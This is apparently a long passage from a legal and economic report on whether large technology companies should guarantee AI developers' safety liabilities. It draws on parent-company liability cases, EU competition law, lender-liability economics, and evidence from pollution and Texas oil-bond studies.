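The UK Supreme Court broadened the approach in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019). About 1,800 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had poisoned their water, and sued the mine's operator and its London-based parent, Vedanta. The court held that no special doctrine governs a parent's liability, which depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm. A parent may be liable for faulty safety policies that it imposed across the group, or for the way it enforced them. It may even be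 liable if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries and then failed to do so. Vedanta had published material describing its oversight of its subsidiaries' environmental standards.

In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), Nigerian communities with more than 40,000 members sued over oil spills from pipelines run by a Shell subsidiary. The Court of Appeal had thrown out the claim against the parent, partly because it thought group-wide standards were not enough to create a duty. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the case go on. It said that what matters is whether the parent managed part of the subsidiary's activities, rather than whether it controlled the company.

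In *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, the courts decided whether the claimants had an arguable case. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and Shell, which disputes the claims, was due to face a full trial in 2027. *Chandler* is therefore the only one of the three in which a court found the parent liable after hearing the evidence.

The Supreme Court treated these cases as ordinary negligence, so its reasoning does not confine the duty to majority owners. Alphabet is still the most obvious target, because Google publishes the safety framework that DeepMind's models must meet, and a claimant could cite it as a public promise of supervision. Amazon has published a safety framework too, but for its own models, and a claimant would struggle to present it as a promise about Anthropic's. All three English cases involved physical harm or pollution. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty to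 prevent purely financial losses, such as those of a business that could not take payments for a week.

The closest American doctrine is negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a safety task for another company must do it with reasonable care, and can be liable to outsiders if carelessness increased the risk or people relied on the work. Michael Lines pleads this claim against OpenAI itself in *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026). A parent company can be liable too, but American courts want evidence that it took over the job. In *Muniz v. National Can* (1984), a worker exposed to lead sued his employer's parent company. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the parent had offered safety guidance but left the subsidiary in charge of safety at the plant.

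### BHP and the Samarco dam

On 5 November 2015 a dam holding iron-ore waste collapsed near Mariana, in south-eastern Brazil. It killed 19 people and sent tens of millions of cubic metres of sludge down the Doce river to the Atlantic. Two mining groups, BHP and Vale, each owned half of Samarco, the company that owned the dam. More than 600,000 people, businesses and municipalities sued BHP in London, where one of the BHP group's two parent companies had its headquarters. Their lawyers valued the claim at up to £36 billion.

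In November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable under Brazilian law on two grounds. Brazilian environmental law makes a "polluter" liable without proof of fault, and the term covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the activity that caused the damage. Mrs Justice O'Farrell held that BHP was a polluter because it had controlled Samarco jointly with Vale and taken part in its operations. She also found BHP at fault under Brazil's civil code. Its representatives sat on Samarco's board and committees, and the owners let the dam be built higher despite signs that it was unstable.

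BHP had argued that Samarco ran its own business and that BHP was only a shareholder. It also pointed to compensation under way in Brazil, where the three companies, BHP, Vale and Samarco, had signed a settlement worth 170 billion reais (about $30 billion) in October 2024. The High Court refused BHP permission to appeal in January 2026, and BHP said it would apply directly to the Court of Appeal. A separate trial is to decide how much BHP owes.

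This judgment shows that a company can be liable for an accident at a business it only half owns. That liability rests largely on Brazil's definition of a polluter, which has no equivalent for AI developers in American or English law. BHP also had more power at Samarco than Microsoft has at OpenAI, because important decisions at Samarco needed both owners' agreement. The finding of fault would apply more easily to AI, because it depended on what BHP's people knew and allowed to happen.

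### Corporate groups in EU law

EU competition law can make a parent company pay for a subsidiary's offence even if the parent knew nothing about it. The law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that can include several companies. If a parent has decisive influence over how its subsidiary behaves in the market, the two form one undertaking, and the European Commission can make them jointly and severally liable for the fine. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may presume decisive influence when the parent owns all the subsidiary's shares. The parent can try to rebut the presumption but seldom succeeds.

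The rule also applies to financial investors. A Goldman Sachs private equity fund had bought Prysmian, an Italian cable maker that belonged to a cartel. The Commission made Goldman jointly liable for €37.3 million of Prysmian's fine, although it did not accuse the bank of taking part. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2021, reasoning that an owner with all the voting rights is in the same position as one with all the shares. A majority stake is not always necessary. Dow and DuPont each owned half of a joint venture that joined a rubber cartel, and in 2013 the court allowed the Commission to hold both liable because they had jointly decided the venture's strategy.

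It is doubtful whether this approach applies to fines on AI developers. Article 101 of the AI Act bases its 3 per cent limit on the worldwide turnover of "providers" and does not mention undertakings, although the Act's article on other offences does. The Act also has no recital (an explanatory passage) like the one in the EU's data protection regulation that refers to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking". The Court of Justice relied on that reference in *ILVA* (2025) when it held that the turnover of the whole undertaking sets the maximum data protection fine.

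Even if the court extended *ILVA* to AI, that would determine only the maximum fine. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion in a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €60 million if only the provider's turnover counts and €9 billion if the group's does. The Commission would still address the decision to the provider, and the Act does not say that a parent must pay if the provider cannot. But a cautious parent should plan for the larger figure, at least until a court rules, because a subsidiary it wants to keep would need its money to pay the fine.

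A backer can also become a provider itself. If Microsoft commissioned a model from OpenAI and sold it under its own name, Microsoft could be directly subject to a provider's duties and fines, whatever its stake in OpenAI.

Neither Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic nor Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI seems to give the investor decisive influence, but contract rights could. In competition cases, a veto over a company's budget or business plan is evidence of influence, so an investor that obtained broad vetoes for safety reasons could become liable for the lab's competition fines too.

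### What safety rights do to a backer's exposure

Suppose the technology company in the first section's example guarantees the developer's debts up to $20 billion in return for the right to read safety tests and veto releases. Shortly before the launch, its reviewers receive a report that simple tricks defeat the model's safeguards. They raise no objection, and criminals later use the model to disable payment systems.

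The victims collect $100 billion from the developer and $20 billion under the guarantee. They can then sue the technology company for negligence over the remaining $280 billion. The cap would not protect the company, because it limits only what a guarantor owes under the guarantee, and the victims never agreed to limit any other claim. The trust that holds the guarantee could require claimants to give up other claims before it pays them, but claimants with the strongest evidence might refuse. The company could ask the developer to indemnify it, but the developer would be bankrupt.

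Had the company signed the same guarantee without those rights, the victims would have a much weaker case, because a promise to pay is not a decision about a model and the company would have had no report to ignore. Reading test results gives a backer the knowledge that an aiding and abetting claim requires, and the claim is stronger if the backer also supplies computing fitted to the lab's needs. A veto makes it easier to argue that the backer shared in the decision. Under *Bestfoods*, ordinary monitoring of a subsidiary did not make a parent the operator of its plant, but that protects a company less if its staff sign off individual releases. A performance guarantee carries a further risk, because a backer that takes over a bankrupt developer's safety tests has plainly undertaken the task and may be liable for doing it badly.

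More exposure does not make liability certain, because in most of these claims the victims must prove that the backer was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the harm. A backer that employs good reviewers, records their reasons and blocks unsafe releases has a defence, and may also prevent the accident. A backer's position in court is weakest if it had a veto and was warned but did nothing.

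## Would a guarantee make an AI developer more careful?

A guarantee gives the backer a reason to want fewer accidents, but the backer usually doesn't decide how the developer tests or monitors its models. Whether the developer takes more care depends on how the guarantee changes the developer's own costs, or on how much the backer can make it do.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab can pay at most $60 billion, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one of its models causes $500 billion of harm. The lab could cut that chance to 0.4 per cent by spending $1 billion a year on a precaution, such as closer monitoring of how customers use the model. Assume that courts would hold the lab liable for all the harm and that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

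The precaution prevents an average of $3 billion of harm a year (0.6 per cent of $500 billion), so it is well worth $1 billion. But the lab can lose only $60 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of $0.36 billion a year (0.6 per cent of $60 billion). A lab that considers only its own money will skip the precaution, which is the judgment-proof problem from the first section. Now suppose a backer guarantees the lab's debts up to $300 billion.

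| | Loss if the accident happens | Average yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $60 billion | $0.36 billion | No |
| Backer | $300 billion | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| Lab and backer together | $360 billion | $2.16 billion | Yes |
| Everyone, including victims | $500 billion | $3 billion | Yes |

The backer would pay for the whole precaution if it could direct the lab to adopt it. The two companies could also split the cost. Together they break even when 0.6 per cent of their combined loss equals $1 billion, so that loss must be about $167 billion. The lab bears $60 billion of it, so the cap must be at least about $107 billion. With a lower cap, the precaution would cost the two companies more than it saved them, even though society would gain.

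The cap also limits how much the companies will spend on precautions. With a $300 billion cap, they would reject one that cost $2.5 billion a year and prevented $3 billion of harm.

These results depend on the backer's estimate of the risk. With a $300 billion cap, it will pay $1 billion a year for the precaution only if it thinks this cuts the yearly chance of an accident by at least a third of a percentage point. A backer that thinks the precaution would cut that chance from 0.1 to 0.04 per cent would expect to save only $0.18 billion a year and would refuse, and nobody has the data to prove its estimate wrong.

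### Fees, recourse and control

The guarantee alone does not change the lab's incentive to be careful, because the lab loses $60 billion in the accident with or without it. A badly drafted guarantee could even weaken that incentive. If victims could claim from the backer first and the backer could not recover the money from the lab, a $300 billion accident would cost the lab nothing.

The backer could charge the lab a fee for the guarantee, which costs an average of $3 billion a year without the precaution and $1.2 billion with it. If the backer charges $3 billion either way, the lab is poorer but still has no reason to buy the precaution. If the fee falls to $1.2 billion when the lab adopts the precaution, the lab saves $1.8 billion in fees as well as its original $0.36 billion, so the $1 billion precaution is worth buying. The backer would have to check that the precaution was in place.

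A backer's right to recover its payment from the lab is worth little if the lab is bankrupt. That right would affect the lab's choice only if the lab expected to survive and repay the backer from later earnings. The lab would have to expect to repay about $107 billion for the precaution to be worth buying.

A cloud company acting as backer could also run the monitoring system itself, or make monitoring a condition of supplying the lab with computing power. The lab's incentive would then hardly matter, because the backer's own saving of $1.8 billion justifies the cost. But a backer that takes part in safety decisions may become liable beyond the cap for its own mistakes (see the previous section).

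### What the lab's owners already stand to lose

The example assumes that the owners can lose only $60 billion, which is too low for a lab with a high stock-market value. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. If an accident destroyed half of that, shareholders would lose $750 billion. The precaution would save them an average of $4.5 billion a year, so they would want it without any guarantee. Even Amazon, which has given no such guarantee, would come close to breaking even if it paid for the precaution alone. Its Anthropic shares were worth $161 billion, and if an accident would wipe them out, the precaution would save it an average of $0.97 billion a year.

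This is a good reason to doubt that a guarantee would change much at a prosperous lab. But a high valuation also makes delay expensive. If a precaution delayed a release, and losing customers to rivals cut a $1.5 trillion valuation by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $15 billion. A valuation can also collapse, and the owners of a lab running out of money have little left to protect. A guarantee would probably improve safety most at struggling labs and at subsidiaries with little money of their own.

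### The case for making owners pay

Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed a much broader remedy than guarantees. If a company could not pay the people it had injured, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Lenders and suppliers could still claim only against the company, because they can bargain for protection.

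The two law professors argued, as Shavell had, that limited liability leads companies to spend too little on precautions and investors to put too much money into dangerous industries. Suppose a lab with the same risks as the one above produces only $2 billion of value a year. Its accidents cost an average of $5 billion a year, or $2 billion if it spends $1 billion on the precaution, so it does more harm than good either way. Its owners bear only $0.6 billion of the accident cost, so they make $1.4 billion a year by keeping it open. If they also had to pay a fair fee for a $300 billion guarantee, they would lose money with or without the precaution, and would close the lab.

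Hansmann and Kraakman's argument is simplest when the only shareholder is a bigger company, as Alphabet is for DeepMind. A large parent can usually pay, and can bear the risk because it has other businesses. But the parent could avoid liability by selling the subsidiary to an owner with few assets. If only parents of wholly owned subsidiaries were liable, a parent could also escape by selling perhaps 5 per cent of the shares to the public. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore wanted shareholders of listed companies to be liable too.

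They also considered joint and several liability. In their example, a rich investor owns 5 per cent of a hotel company whose other owners have no money. If a fire left a $200 million shortfall, the investor could owe all of it, instead of $10 million under proportional liability. The larger debt gives the investor a strong reason to check the hotel's safety and insurance, but proportional liability is much easier to apply to a company with thousands of shareholders.

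A guarantee from one backer would affect a lab's directors differently from a rule that made all shareholders liable. In the $500 billion accident, the lab would be $440 billion short. If the shareholders together owed that amount, directors who served them would want the precaution. If one investor had guaranteed $300 billion instead, the other shareholders would still lose only their investments, and they might prefer to skip the precaution and save the $1 billion.

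A practical objection to making shareholders liable is that victims would have to sue thousands of them. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes instead holding liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrong, whether or not they own shares, so that one lawsuit would usually be enough. That rule would reach Alphabet and SpaceX, but probably not Amazon, which does not control Anthropic.

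### Why liable financiers might reduce care

Economists have also argued that making a financier liable can cause more accidents. Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) models a firm whose owner borrows money and could not pay for a serious accident. Boyer and Laffont's *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (1995) explains the mechanism. The owner decides how careful to be by comparing what they would have left with and without an accident. A serious accident leaves the owner with nothing, whether or not the lender is liable. But a liable lender charges more for the loan to cover its risk, and the owner can pay the extra only if there is no accident. The owner therefore gains less from avoiding an accident and takes less care.

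In the lab example, this effect is trivial. A flat $3 billion fee for the guarantee leaves the lab's owners with $57 billion to protect instead of $60 billion, so the precaution saves them $0.34 billion a year instead of $0.36 billion. But if the yearly chance of an accident were 10 per cent, the fair fee would be $30 billion. The owners would have only $30 billion left to protect, and a precaution that cut the chance by the same 0.6 percentage points would save them half as much as it would without the fee. The argument is therefore most worrying for labs that are both very dangerous and short of money.

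Pitchford concluded that partial liability for lenders is more efficient than either full liability or none. Boyer and Laffont objected that this assumes the owner's wealth is fixed, although a lender could insist on a richer owner. In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford accepted that the harmful effect of lender liability is weaker when the creditor is wealthy and has strong bargaining power. Amazon and Google are wealthy, and they have strong bargaining power over Anthropic because it depends on them for computing power.

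In their own model, in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1994), Boyer and Laffont found that the result depends on what the bank can observe. If the bank can observe both the firm's profits and its care, full liability leads to the right amount of care and lending. If it can observe care but not profits, full liability makes the bank lend too little. If it can observe profits but not care, it can encourage care only by rewarding the firm for avoiding accidents, which may be very expensive. In the lab example, the backer would have to add about $107 billion to what the lab keeps in an accident-free year before the lab would choose the precaution unprompted.

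No backer would pay that, so it would either withdraw its money or put up with a careless lab. Boyer and Laffont found that when banks are fully liable, they can abandon worthwhile projects, and firms can still take too little care. Partial liability does better if the project is valuable enough. Otherwise, the government may need to add a subsidy. An AI backer would need to inspect the lab's precautions directly, because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence that the lab was careful.

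Financiers may also be more willing to rescue a firm after an accident if they are liable, as *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?* finds for banks. A backer that would owe $300 billion if a lab collapsed might lend it money to settle the claims and carry on. The lab's owners could then keep part of their investment, and if they expected this, they would have less reason to be careful.

The 2008 *Apex Oil* court ruling provided a test of some of these predictions. It made it harder for bankrupt companies to escape some pollution clean-up duties, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examined companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals covered by the ruling. Their bond prices fell and their loans became more expensive, as the theorists predicted, but they also took more care and polluted less. Creditors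 have unusual power over a company near bankruptcy, though, and an investor with non-voting shares in a healthy lab would have much less.

### Evidence from American factories

The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution, which allows a more direct test of whether parents' liability affects care. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used the fact that the ruling changed the law only in parts of the country. Before it, some federal appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or could have controlled it. Others already required claimants to pierce the corporate veil, so parents there gained little from the decision.

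The two economists compared plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, using the toxic emissions reports that companies file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, to separate the effect of the ruling from changes in a particular company or product.

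In regions where parent companies gained protection, their plants released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than plants elsewhere. The increase was about 17 per cent for plants whose parents were publicly traded. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which suggests that nothing else in those regions caused the change.

Output and employment hardly changed, but the plants cut back on precautions, making 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment and production methods that would have reduced waste. Investors seem to have expected parent companies to benefit, since shares in those most exposed to the decision did about 1 per cent better than others around the time of the oral arguments.

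Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries and from parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. It is another reason to expect a guarantee to have less effect on a rich lab.

The study is good evidence that a parent's liability changes what its subsidiaries spend on precautions, and it applies most directly to Alphabet and SpaceX. It is of little use for Amazon or Microsoft, because the database counts a company as a parent only if it owns at least half the voting shares. Factory managers can measure waste every year and know roughly how to reduce it. A lab trying to prevent an accident that has never happened has no comparable measure, so it could respond less or spend on the wrong precautions.

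### Moving dangerous work to smaller companies

A backer that faced liability could also move dangerous work to another firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied harms such as diseases that workers develop years after exposure. The delay gives a company time to hand the dangerous stage of production to a separate firm, which may have no money by the time the victims sue.

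Ringleb and Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980 small firms formed at a faster rate in hazardous industries than elsewhere, according to Hansmann and Kraakman. They attributed much of the growth to companies avoiding liability rules, which had become tougher in the early 1970s. But they did not report how many of the small firms belonged to larger ones. That number matters because a parent guarantee could only deal with dangerous work that a large company puts in a subsidiary, which it still owns, and not with work it hands to an independent contractor.

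Later evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states as they adopted strict liability, which holds polluters liable without proof of fault. Accidental releases became less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but they did not necessarily become more numerous.

In the oil industry, risky assets still pass to weaker owners. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. The wells produce similar amounts after the transfer, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

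AI developers could easily move some work to companies that the guarantee doesn't cover. A backer that had guaranteed a lab's debts could license a model to a start-up with 20 employees, which would adapt it for a risky use and release it under its own name. Training the most capable models would be harder to hand over because it costs billions of dollars, which few poorly funded companies could afford. Evasion is therefore more likely when companies adapt and release models than when they train them. A guarantee that also covered later users of the model would be harder to evade than one that covered only the lab.

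### Texas oil producers

The best evidence on what happens when companies must find someone else to guarantee their obligations comes from Texas. A 2001 law there required oil and gas producers to buy cover, usually a surety bond, for damage they might not be able to pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price depended on a driller's finances and safety record, as in the version of the lab example where a lower risk means a lower fee.

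The rule took effect in March 2002, and each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower used this timing to separate the rule's effect from changes in oil prices and other events. The following figures come from the study's online appendix.

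| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in a year | About 10% | About 16% in the first year |
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving | 16.5% in the previous year | 28.3% in the first year |
| Largest fifth of producers leaving | 7.0% in the previous year | 7.1% in the first year |
| Wells abandoned by departing firms | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |

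When drillers had to buy cover, the rate of rule violations fell by about 23 per cent. Small drillers broke water-protection rules less often, while large drillers' record hardly changed. Smaller firms' output fell by about 5 per cent, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest was expensive to produce and may have done more harm than good.

The study shows that an outside party's guarantee can improve safety if that party charges for risk and can refuse to give the guarantee. But the Texas bond sellers had thousands of customers with track records, and four-fifths of these producers had annual revenue of about $1 million or less. A company guaranteeing an AI lab would have to price a much larger risk with hardly any past accidents to learn from.

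Much of the improvement in Texas came from careless firms leaving and larger ones taking over their production. If governments required every advanced AI lab to have a guarantor, DeepMind and xAI could turn to their parent companies, while independent labs might have to sell themselves to a large technology company or stop work. That would make the industry safer only if the labs with the richest owners were also the most careful. In Texas the larger drillers had better records, but there is no similar evidence for AI.

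## Why would backers refuse?

An independent lab would need one of its backers to agree to be its guarantor, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have good reasons to refuse. None of them has published a reason for not guaranteeing a lab's safety obligations, and no regulator has publicly asked them for such a guarantee. Some of their likely reasons appear in documents they produced for other purposes, such as accounts and evidence to competition regulators. For example, in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recorded Microsoft's argument that neither its investments nor its contractual rights gave it control of OpenAI. The other reasons are inferred from what a guarantee would cost them.

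| Reason to refuse | Evidence from the backers themselves |
|---|---|
| Nobody can price the loss | Alphabet's rent backstops all have a maximum, though it has accepted open-ended indemnities for familiar claims |
| The backer has little control | Microsoft told the CMA that it did not control OpenAI |
| Other shareholders would benefit for nothing | Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google for backing the Kentucky lease |
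| The lab is a rival | No statement, but Google and Microsoft both sell competing models |
| A disaster would also hurt the backer | Alphabet's profits already rise and fall with the value of its AI stakes |
| Credit ratings, directors' duties, signals to investors | No statement |

### A loss that nobody can price

The fair yearly price of a guarantee is the chance that someone will call on it that year, multiplied by what the guarantor would then lose. Suppose a backer guarantees $100 billion, and any accident that triggers the guarantee uses the full amount. The backer would also want payment for keeping that much money or borrowing capacity in reserve. The last column is based on an assumed cost of 3 per cent a year for this reserve.

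| Yearly chance of a call | Expected yearly loss | With the reserve charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | $8 billion |

Experts could defend any of these probabilities, because no lab has caused such an accident. A backer that based its fee on a 1 per cent risk might be overestimating the risk tenfold or underestimating it fivefold. The reserve charge narrows the range of prices, but makes even a very safe lab expensive to guarantee. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on chips, power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a fee of $4 billion a year, or $1 billion a quarter, would add about a tenth to that bill.

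Guaranteeing rent is cheaper than guaranteeing safety commitments because the guarantor can sublet the property to recover some of what it pays. If Alphabet recovered 80 per cent of its payments this way, as in the earlier example, a $100 billion rent guarantee with a 1 per cent annual chance of being called would have an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year instead of $1 billion. A safety guarantor gets only a claim on a bankrupt lab. It could take the lab's models as security, but a regulator might have just ordered the most valuable one off the market.

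Capping the guarantee solves part of the problem. A $10 billion guarantee is just as hard to price as an uncapped one, but the backer could afford to get the price wrong. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Alphabet's third-quarter operating income as $40.58 billion, so paying out the full guarantee would cost it less than a month of that income.

A small cap costs more per dollar of cover than a large one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that leaves victims at least $10 billion short, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of one that leaves them $100 billion short. The first $10 billion of cover then has an expected cost of at least $100 million a year, while the last $10 billion of a $100 billion guarantee might cost little more than $20 million. A cap may also fail to hold, as BP's did after Deepwater Horizon, and it would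 not limit claims for the backer's own negligence.

The objection that nobody can price the risk is also less convincing from a company that already owns shares in the lab. An accident could wipe out Google's $147 billion of Anthropic shares, and anyone who holds such shares has accepted some estimate of that risk, at least implicitly. Unlike a shareholder, a guarantor bears losses without gaining if the lab does well. A large enough fee would make up for that, as would rights to buy shares cheaply, like those Google received for backing TeraWulf.

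### Little control, and the cost of getting more

Microsoft's experience with OpenAI shows that a large investment can bring little control. Its early agreements let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreements removed the right. When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public announcement. It then obtained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products.

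Google had even less say at Anthropic when the CMA investigated their partnership. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but so could other investors. None of the agreements on computing, distribution or funding required Google's consent to Anthropic's decisions. The CMA found that Amazon had similar consultation rights, and a right to hear first about any possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer.

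But backers can do more than their formal rights suggest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a lab's profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they can push it towards profit even if ordinary shareholders are weak. After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to resign. Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA concluded that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that staff and executives were also important. It found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, partly because it supplied the lab's computing power.

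A backer with that much leverage could probably negotiate the right to inspect safety tests or block a release. It might not want those rights, because they could make it liable for its own mistakes, change its accounting and attract scrutiny from competition regulators.

American accounting rules distinguish three levels of investor involvement. A passive investor generally reports its shares at their market value or, if they do not trade, at a value based on recent deals. An investor with significant influence normally uses the equity method, reporting its share of the company's profits and losses. An investor with control consolidates the company, combining the company's accounts with its own.

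A guarantee could make Microsoft report losses on OpenAI larger than its whole investment. Microsoft accounts for its stake using the equity method, and OpenAI's losses cut Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. An investor using this method normally stops recording losses once they have used up the value of its investment, but it may have to keep recording them if it has guaranteed the company's obligations.

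Alphabet's accounts would change much more if it controlled Anthropic. It would have to add Anthropic's sales, losses and debts to its own, and it could no longer count Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue, because consolidated accounts leave out transactions between companies in the same group. Those payments will average at least $16.7 billion a year until 2033.

The risk of consolidation is a reason for backers to avoid broad powers over a lab, but a weak reason to refuse a guarantee. Consolidation does not make a parent legally liable for the lab's debts. When deciding whether to consolidate, accountants also disregard "protective rights", which safeguard an investor without giving it power over the company's main activities. A right to block a release after a failed safety test might qualify, but a general say over releases probably would not, because a lab makes its money by releasing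 models.

**Merger review.** British law recognises three levels of control: owning a controlling interest, being able to determine another company's policy, and being able to materially influence that policy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate when a company reaches any of these levels or moves up to a higher one. One example the CMA gives of material influence is a right to veto proposed policies.

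The same safety veto could therefore have different consequences for different backers. Microsoft has acknowledged having material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and it is now too late for the CMA to review that step. A narrow veto would probably not let Microsoft determine OpenAI's policy, so it would be unlikely to lead to a new British review. But in 2024 the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. A veto over Anthropic's releases could give Google that influence and lead to an investigation. In 2024, Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million needed to meet the CMA's turnover test. Parliament has since raised the threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic's British sales have probably passed it.

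A guarantee might give a backer influence over a lab even without a veto. The CMA considers whether a financier could threaten to withdraw a loan to change a company's policy. If a lab needed a guarantee to operate and its backer could cancel at short notice, the backer could make the same kind of threat. A fixed term with no right to cancel would remove most of that threat.

In January 2025, the US FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had gained some consultation, control and exclusivity rights, and warned that such deals could restrict other companies' access to computing power and engineers. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* predicted that the Trump administration would concentrate on the report's observations about big technology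 companies, while Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance under Trump uncertain.

A review may also end without a ban. The CMA investigated Microsoft and OpenAI for 15 months, then found that it had no power to act. Even if it had found a merger, it would still have had to show harm to competition, and a veto tied to published safety tests would be easier to defend than one over products or prices. But the risk of a review is enough to make a cautious legal department advise against asking for a veto. None of this applies to Alphabet and DeepMind or to SpaceX and xAI, because those parents already control their labs and include them in their consolidated accounts.

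### Paying to protect other shareholders

If Google alone guaranteed Anthropic's obligations, it would bear the whole cost but receive only 13.4 per cent of any benefit to the company. Suppose the guarantee cost Google $2 billion a year and was worth $10 billion a year to Anthropic's shareholders, because customers trusted the company more. Google's share of the gain would be $1.34 billion, so it would lose money. Amazon would gain $1.46 billion without paying anything. Their combined gain would be $2.8 billion, so both could profit by splitting the cost, but each would profit more if the other paid all of it.

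This problem mostly disappears if the lab pays for its own guarantee. If Anthropic paid Google a $2 billion fee, all of Anthropic's shareholders would bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. Such a fee wouldn't be new, since Google already charges for its Kentucky backstop. A lab short of cash could pay in new shares, which would also spread the cost across its owners, but the backer might not want more shares in a struggling lab.

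The other shareholders could benefit from the guarantee after an accident. If the backer paid the victims and did not ask the lab to repay it, the lab might survive, and investors who had contributed nothing to the payment would keep their shares. A backer could prevent this by requiring repayment, in shares if necessary.

### Insuring a rival

The FTC pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models. The CMA found that Google and Anthropic competed to supply models, access for software developers, and chatbots. If Anthropic collapsed, some of its customers would move to Gemini, so under a guarantee Google would be paying to keep a competitor trustworthy.

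Although Google competes with Anthropic, it has invested in the company and backed its leases, so it evidently expects to earn more from Anthropic's success than it loses in Gemini sales. Rivalry alone is therefore unlikely to make Google refuse to guarantee Anthropic's safety commitments.

Rivalry is a better reason to worry about the rights that come with a guarantee. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives. A backer with a veto could cite a safety concern to hold up a competing model while it finished its own. Safety tests also reveal what an unreleased model can do, so Anthropic might refuse a guarantee that let Google's staff read the results. An independent evaluator could inspect the model and tell the backer only whether it had passed, but the backer would then have to rely on the evaluator's judgment with a very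 large debt at stake.

### Losses that arrive together

An accident that bankrupted a lab would probably hurt its backer in several ways at once. Alphabet's results already depend heavily on its shareholdings. In the first half of 2026, gains on shares made up 63 per cent of Alphabet's pre-tax profit. In the third quarter its operating income rose 30 per cent, but its net income fell 24 per cent, largely because it lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, Xinhua reported.

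If an accident destroyed Anthropic after Google had guaranteed $100 billion of its obligations, Google would owe the $100 billion and lose its Anthropic shares, worth $147 billion. If the shock spread through the industry, landlords could also call on Google's rent backstops, which totalled $48 billion in September for all the tenants it covers. The loss could reach $295 billion, nearly half of Alphabet's $640 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of June. This is a worst case, because the backstops fall due over many years and Alphabet could use or sublet some of the buildings.

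Alphabet would probably survive, but it might have to raise money during an AI slump. It reported $242 billion of cash and marketable securities in June, but $87 billion of that was shares, mostly in SpaceX, which would probably fall too. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet's capital spending was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter.

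The bond insurers Ambac and MBIA are the standard warning to guarantors. They started in the 1970s by insuring the bonds of American cities and states, which rarely default. They later insured securities built from home loans, and by 2007 each had promised to cover well over $100 of debt payments for every dollar of its capital. This was safe only if borrowers did not default together. When house prices fell across the country, many of the mortgage securities defaulted. Both companies lost their top credit ratings in June 2008, and few people would buy insurance from them afterwards. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. MBIA survived, but it moved its municipal business into a separate company in 2009, and banks relying on its other guarantees spent years challenging the split in court.

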